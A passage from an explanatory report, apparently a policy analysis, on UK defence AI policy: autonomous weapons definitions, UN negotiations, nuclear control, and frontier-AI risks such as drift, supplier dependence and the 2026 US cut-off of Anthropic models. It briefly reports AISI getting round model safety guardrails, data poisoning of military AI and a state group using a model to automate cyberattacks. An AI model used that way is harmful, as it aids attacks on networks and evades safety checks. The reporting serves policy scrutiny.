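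| Train operators to understand a system's limits and override it | Agreed, but operators need less technical knowledge than engineers |
| Show Parliament that legal reviews can handle weapons that keep learning, with thresholds for a new review | Described the process, set no thresholds |
| Lead efforts towards a swift international agreement, with a ban on systems that cannot comply with the law | Existing law is effective; the UK will stay active in UN talks |
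| Lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications | Repeated its promise of human political control |
| Extend the ethics panel's remit to autonomous weapons | Considered this already within the panel's remit |
| Publish the panel's minutes and an annual transparency report | Promised the minutes, was considering regular reports |
| Publish annual spending on AI in defence | Costs are hard to separate; it was looking for a better method |

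The reply about the ethics panel is a little generous, because the panel had played no part in writing the policy on autonomous weapons.

The sharpest disagreement was over definitions. The committee thought the UK could not make meaningful policy or take a full part in international talks without defining autonomous weapons. It proposed to call a weapon "fully" autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force and the operator need not step in again. Witnesses had told the committee that a definition need not be complicated. In a transcript published by UK Parliament, the roboticist Noel Sharkey credited the United States with a one-line definition and said most states now had some version of it. He was concerned with the delegation of the decision to kill. Watts recommended a definition in line with those of allies such as the United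 States.

The government refused because it feared that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a ban. It also objected that the committee's wording describes what a weapon could do at one stage of its life and leaves out the controls on it, so a ban could apply to a system even if its operators had blocked all its autonomous functions.

The wording was not new to British officials. Article 36 (2023) quotes almost identical language from a paper that the United States had submitted to UN talks with British support. The government seems to have had less difficulty with the words than with making them official at home. Under the committee's definition, the ship's defences might count as fully autonomous, because they fire without further intervention. The UK has promised not to have fully autonomous weapons, so it would then have had to change either the promise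 or the example. The word "lethal" might have exempted the defences, since shooting down a missile usually kills nobody, but Article 36 criticises that word on the grounds that death is a possible outcome of using a weapon, not a feature of it.

A better argument for caution about definitions is that decisions may be spread across several systems, from software on board a weapon to data processing in the cloud. Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, made this point at an event described by UNA-UK. A definition applied to one weapon at a time could miss a network such as the Army's ASGARD, where one system finds the target and another fires. This is perhaps a reason to define the whole chain rather than go without a definition.

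### Nuclear weapons

The UK has promised to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, which makes this commitment firmer than its policy on autonomous weapons. It also encourages other nuclear states to make the same promise.

The Lords committee asked the government to go further and seek an international prohibition on AI throughout nuclear command, control and communications, because it was worried that AI's existing weaknesses could make a crisis escalate. The British promise allows AI in those systems as long as politicians keep control of the weapons. For example, software could analyse signs of an incoming attack and pass its conclusion to the prime minister. The prime minister would still decide whether to fire, but could be deciding within minutes, in response to an attack that the software had wrongly detected.

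### Existing law or a new treaty?

The UK opposes a new treaty, arguing first that humanitarian law already prohibits the weapons people worry about and applies to any technology. In Annex C, the Ministry adds that states would struggle to agree on technical definitions, that new technology could make a treaty outdated or easy to get around, and that talks can only succeed if the main military powers take part. It would rather agree on norms for responsible use and on the characteristics that would make a weapon unable to comply with the law.

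In 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence said it expected adversaries to use international pressure and legal instruments to hold back legitimate British research while pursuing unsafe weapons themselves. That year, the UK government's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* argued that states committed to peace would need to embrace the opportunities of AI.

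Campaigners do not think the existing law is enough. Article 36 wants the law to require human control over individual attacks. In July 2024 it addressed a paper on a treaty to the new Labour government, citing earlier speeches by David Lammy and John Healey, who had just become ministers (Article 36, 2024). Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, also calls for new international law to ensure human control over the use of force. Drone Wars UK asks its supporters to urge their MPs to oppose "killer robots", and it called its assessment of the 2022 policy *Fine words, Few assurances*.

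The two sides are closer on principle than this suggests, because both accept that some weapons could never be lawful. They disagree about whether general principles will restrain a state that wants such a weapon. The drone example supports the campaigners, since two honest lawyers could apply proportionality to the long flight and reach different answers, and a treaty with specific limits would reduce that disagreement. The UK's worry about adversaries is legitimate, but a state willing to break a treaty would probably ignore voluntary norms too. The worry is a stronger argument against a treaty that only the UK and its friends would join.

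### The UK's record at the United Nations

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Since 2023, a group of government experts has had the task of writing, by consensus, the "elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it will be. The UK supported that task. Earlier in 2023, it co-sponsored draft articles on autonomous weapons and joined 51 other states in stating that humanitarian law would automatically prohibit some such weapons.

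The UK and the United States were among the 166 states that voted for the UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and 15 states abstained, including China, India and Israel. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the resolution created a new UN forum for discussing these weapons, so the UK was willing to support talks outside its preferred group.

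The next UN General Assembly resolution asked states to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The Assembly's First Committee passed it in November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The final vote in December was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the catalogue entry for the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Another resolution won 163 votes in October 2026, according to the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These totals do not show how the UK voted in either year.

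Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) ranks the UK about ninth by number of speeches among the 49 countries that spoke in the expert group in March 2026. The count doesn't show what British diplomats argued. By September, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text.

Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed that month on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. A year earlier, SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, had described states as divided on definitions after more than a decade of talks. Since the group works by consensus, the UK cannot have blocked the text. The agreement weakens the argument that states cannot agree on a definition, though it does not give the UK a working definition of its own.

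The convention's review conference in November 2026 then had to decide what to do with the text. Halfway through, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. After a night of negotiations, the 128 participating states settled on a weaker compromise and agreed to draft an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Human Rights Watch called the result "disappointing".

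States did not agree to start negotiating a new protocol and left the expert group to recommend whether its text should be binding, as the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the compromise to opposition from "big arms-producing nations like the US and Russia", which leaves the UK's role unclear.

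Changes of government seem to have made little difference to the UK's position on autonomous weapons. Under Labour, the armed forces minister Luke Pollard called compliance with humanitarian law "absolutely essential" and spoke of international dialogue, much as his Conservative predecessors had. There is no public sign that Andy Burnham's government has changed the position. The Ministry promised to develop its legal and ethical framework before that government took office, and the government appears not to have published a replacement for Annex C.

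## How does the Ministry treat the security risks of the most capable AI models?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, most of which come from American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These models create three security risks for the UK Ministry of Defence. Hostile states or groups could use them, models the Ministry uses could fail, and foreign companies or governments could cut off its access. The Ministry appears to have published no separate policy on frontier AI. Its general strategy and rules partly cover all three risks, but its leaders have spoken about frontier models mostly as an advantage the armed forces must not miss.

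### Hostile use, escalation and extreme risks

The Ministry's 2022 strategy did not treat general-purpose models as a separate class. It was published five months before ChatGPT made them famous, but its warnings still apply to them quite well. The Ministry expected adversaries to use AI in ways that the UK would find unacceptable on legal, ethical or safety grounds. It worried about disinformation and about cyberattacks too fast for human-monitored systems to stop. It also expected attacks on British AI, for example by "poisoning" the data a system learns from or corrupting hardware in the supply chain.

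A cyberattack close to the predicted one happened in late 2025. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* cites Anthropic's account, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Cole and Wilkinson point to a September 2026 Anthropic report on the use of AI for cyberattacks, weapon development and influence operations. The public knows about these cases because Anthropic chose to publish them. The Ministry does not appear to have said whether anyone has used frontier models against its own networks, though it would have good reasons to keep some of that secret.

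Officials were also concerned in 2022 that AI could make a crisis worse by accident. For example, a British surveillance drone might stray across a border because someone had tampered with its navigation. The other side might think this was deliberate and respond within seconds if its defences were automated. The Ministry proposed codes of conduct and other confidence-building measures, including talks with potential adversaries. It also noted that in a crisis it could be crucial to know whether a machine was using AI.

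In the strategy, the Ministry also promised to consider "extreme and even existential risks", meaning risks that could threaten humanity's survival. It said it would study the strategic effects of AI through war games, scenarios and red-teaming, in which people play the attacker. It did not name an extreme scenario or describe what would count as a warning sign. Elsewhere in the strategy it wrote that AI "is not itself a threat", which suggests that it saw human enemies as the main danger. That view is harder to hold for a system that could cause serious harm without anyone intending it.

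### Who watches the frontier models?

Most of the government's work on frontier AI takes place outside the Ministry. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the science and technology department, tests leading models for dangerous abilities. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations on how to defend their computers. The Ministry is responsible for its own networks, the AI it uses and military operations.

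A minister described part of this arrangement to the House of Lords on 16 June 2026. According to the official record, Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AISI had tested Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, before their release. It had also written guidance with the NCSC on preparing cyber defences for frontier AI. One peer said that AISI had found ways around the models' safety guardrails and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer asked for a legal power to delay dangerous launches, but the minister did not offer one. Although the subject was national security, none of the ten speakers mentioned the Ministry of Defence.

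The AI minister, rather than a defence minister, spoke for the government in October. Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that the minister had called frontier AI a question of both national security and "democratic power".

No published agreement seems to set out how the Ministry and AISI divide the work. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it announced that AISI would work with Dstl, the Ministry's research arm, to assess the risks of frontier AI. In its leadership letter of June 2026, the Ministry said it also planned to explore rapid model evaluation with AISI. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article on the website of the trade body techUK, describes the testing by AISI, Dstl and the Defence AI Centre (DAIC) as fragmented and short of resources.

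There is a good case for letting one specialist body test frontier models for the whole government. But AISI tests for public danger, such as whether a model will help someone make a weapon, so the Ministry has to find out for itself whether the same model can summarise intelligence reports reliably for a commander.

The Ministry's clearest recent statement about frontier models was about how quickly to adopt them. In June 2026 Sir Richard Knighton, the Chief of the Defence Staff, said that the armed forces would have a clear advantage if they could adopt new models as they appear, every six months or quicker. "If we don't, we'll lose," he added, according to City AM's *UK defence chief*. Adopting models at that rate would also require the armed forces to test each new one within months.

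### Why a model can pass its tests and fail later

A machine-learning model can become less accurate if conditions in the field change after testing, even if its software stays the same. Engineers call this drift.

Military models can degrade faster than civilian ones because an enemy is looking for their mistakes and trying to cause more of them. For example, the hypothetical software that marks military vehicles in drone video may perform well on tanks as they looked last year. If crews then weld metal cages onto the turrets to stop drones, the tanks no longer have the outline that the model learned. An enemy who notices this will add more cages.

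If a supplier runs a frontier model on its own computers, it can update or replace the model, so staff may use a different model from the one the Ministry tested.

CSIS, the Washington think tank, warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use, and cites research suggesting that the risk rises as models become more advanced. Cole and Wilkinson recount allegations that an American strike on a school during the war in Iran relied on out-of-date data, that an algorithm reportedly identified the target, and that human oversight did not catch the error. If the allegations are right, the outdated data and inadequate checking were as much at fault as the algorithm.

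The Ministry requires teams to monitor systems in service. It has also built the AI Model Arena, which tests models in realistic missions with varied inputs and deliberate interference. This is more useful than a fixed set of test questions, but CSIS found that the arena is not permanently established and has no defined process for using its results in later monitoring. The Ministry does not appear to have published the arena's results or a record of AI failures in service.

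### Contracts written for hardware

An ordinary defence contract specifies a product and a delivery test, and the buyer pays when the product passes. This works reasonably well for a lorry, which will perform much the same a year later if it is maintained. An AI system may need new data and retraining within months, so the contract has to specify who does that work and who pays for it.

Ownership is also a problem because the Ministry's standard contract conditions for intellectual property deal with patents, designs and technical documents. CSIS points out that they were not designed for training data or model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. The Ministry could have every manual for a system and still be unable to retrain it or move it to another supplier. JSP 936 provides for access to weights and data, but in practice this depends on the supplier's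 cooperation.

The think tank's 2026 brief, by Di Cooke, has six recommendations. Two of them concern contracts.

| Problem | What CSIS would put in the contract |
|---|---|
| The supplier fails or refuses access | A neutral third party holds copies of the data, weights and settings; the Ministry can step in or use a successor named in advance |
| The supplier withdraws or changes the service | A minimum notice period |
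| Moving to another supplier means rebuilding the system | Tools and documents for running the model elsewhere |
| The product has hidden foreign dependencies | Disclosure of underlying models, outside components and the countries where the computing happens |
| Performance declines unnoticed | Funded monitoring and retraining, with agreed triggers and a named person who decides |
| Full retesting takes too long for small updates | A faster route for routine updates, but not for material changes |

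The other four recommendations are to train buyers, agree a common vocabulary for describing AI systems, make the arena permanent and develop a market of independent assessors. The brief proposes that AISI help with the training and the vocabulary. There is no public sign so far that the Ministry has adopted the recommendations as a package.

The retraining triggers look like the easiest improvement, since they mostly require the two sides to settle early what they would otherwise argue about later. Depositing weights with a third party is harder. A small British firm might agree to it to win a large contract. A frontier company would probably refuse, because its weights are among its most valuable assets, and American export rules might forbid the transfer anyway. A notice period has a similar limit, because it does not bind the supplier's government.

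### The "kill switch" worry

In British debates about AI, "kill switch" has two meanings. Members of the House of Lords want the UK government to have emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, as Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. In defence, the phrase refers to the fear that the United States could disable technology that British forces depend on. Washington could do this without a hidden button, by stopping updates or banning exports, and a company could do it by closing an account.

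In 2022 the Ministry committed to sorting critical AI technologies into those the UK must be able to obtain at home, those it would develop with allies, and those so common that they pose little security risk. It does not appear to have published the list. JSP 936 also requires an assessment of foreign export controls, so that the Ministry keeps the "necessary Freedom of Action" to operate and modify its AI.

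Meanwhile, its ties to American suppliers have grown. In September 2025 the government formed a strategic partnership with Palantir, an American software company, and the June 2026 leadership letter relies on Washington's help to obtain American models. On 22 September 2026 Burnham announced an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States. Cole and Wilkinson list its aims as making the two countries' forces work together better, using AI for defence and protecting critical infrastructure. They do not list guaranteed access to American models.

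Cole and Wilkinson expect British reliance on the United States to continue, and report that some policymakers fear becoming more dependent on an untrustworthy ally. They want the government to reduce the risk through mandatory testing, openness about how it deploys AI, and efforts to shape international rules. Otherwise, they argue, rapid investment could undermine the security it is supposed to provide. Phil Tinline is more hopeful about independence in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch* (2026), an article for Chatham House's magazine *The World Today*. He accepts that American defence technology is the most advanced and that using it somewhat reduces the UK's sovereignty, but he thinks Britain can develop its own AI without giving up either its autonomy or the alliance.

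The two arguments are compatible. Testing would help the Ministry avoid a bad American model, but it would still need an alternative in case it lost access to a good one. A British alternative would also need testing.

Companies can also withdraw access for their own reasons. According to the techUK article, in February 2026 the US military faced losing an Anthropic system that it used across its operations, and it had no adequate substitute. Anthropic considered current AI too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and the US government disagreed. In a similar dispute, the UK would have less influence over an American company than the US government has.

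### The cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, two days after the date on the Ministry's letter, the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. One peer told the Lords that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply. The order applied to cyber defenders from partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models for all users, including Americans.

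The Trump administration said it feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services could use the models and that others could use them for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The British government was "in touch" with Washington. By 22 June it was lobbying for an exemption, but reports suggested it would not get one, according to Chandler's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (2026).

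Washington lifted the order at the end of the month. Fable 5 returned on 1 July after nationality checks were introduced, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organisations, according to SC Magazine UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*. The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners.

The public record does not show whether the cut-off affected British defence users, and the Ministry does not appear to have said whether it is now approved for Mythos 5. Any unit using either model would have lost it for more than two weeks. The practical damage was probably small, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days, too short a time for many people to depend on it, and the order named only the two newest models. A ban during an operation on models that the armed forces had used for a year would be much more serious.

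The episode settled one part of the argument about dependence by showing that being an ally gave the UK no protection. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, pointed to a less obvious danger, which is that British technology companies that build on American models would fall behind if such bans became frequent. If one of those companies supplied the Ministry, the Ministry would still depend on the United States, even though its supplier was British. The disclosure clause that CSIS proposes is therefore more valuable than it may look.

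### What British suppliers can and cannot replace

According to CSIS, a cross-government directive of March 2026 tells departments to prioritise British AI suppliers. The government has also set aside £1.6 billion for "sovereign" AI, with £500 million for AI companies and £1.1 billion for hardware. The minister in the Lords defined sovereignty mainly as the leverage gained by making things other countries cannot do without. Such leverage might deter a future American ban, but it would not give the armed forces an immediate replacement model if a ban were imposed.

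The first two awards from a separate £180 million procurement programme, announced on 2 December 2026, come closer to meeting that need. One is Arondite's contract for model-swapping software. The other gives Doubleword, a company founded by university researchers, £2 million over 18 months to run leading open-weight models on British infrastructure for the whole government. Developers release these models' weights, so a user with enough computing power can keep a copy that nobody can withdraw remotely. According to the Cabinet Office, Doubleword also aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output.

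Together the two contracts cost £5.1 million, which is inexpensive, but they provide less protection than they seem to. Software for swapping models helps only if a good substitute exists and the Ministry has tested it for each important use before an emergency. Many of the most popular open-weight models are Chinese, and Lord Tarassenko, who advises the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that the UK should not rely on Chinese models. Running one on British computers would prevent a remote shutdown, but the Ministry would still have to check for the kind of data poisoning it warned about in 2022.

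The UK could train its own model instead. Tarassenko said the Turing Institute could lead a team to do so for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars", but the minister made no commitment. RUSI reports that BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and other companies plan to help design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". A model that costs millions is unlikely to match ones that cost billions, and a more expensive British project would compete with other defence spending.

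A slightly weaker model may be adequate for sorting maintenance records or answering questions about pay, but the lost performance matters more in cyber defence. RUSI judges that open-weight models have nearly caught up on some cyber tests, but that closed models are still the best at the hardest tasks in exploiting software flaws. If the Ministry searched its networks with a weaker model, an attacker with a stronger one could find flaws the Ministry had missed.
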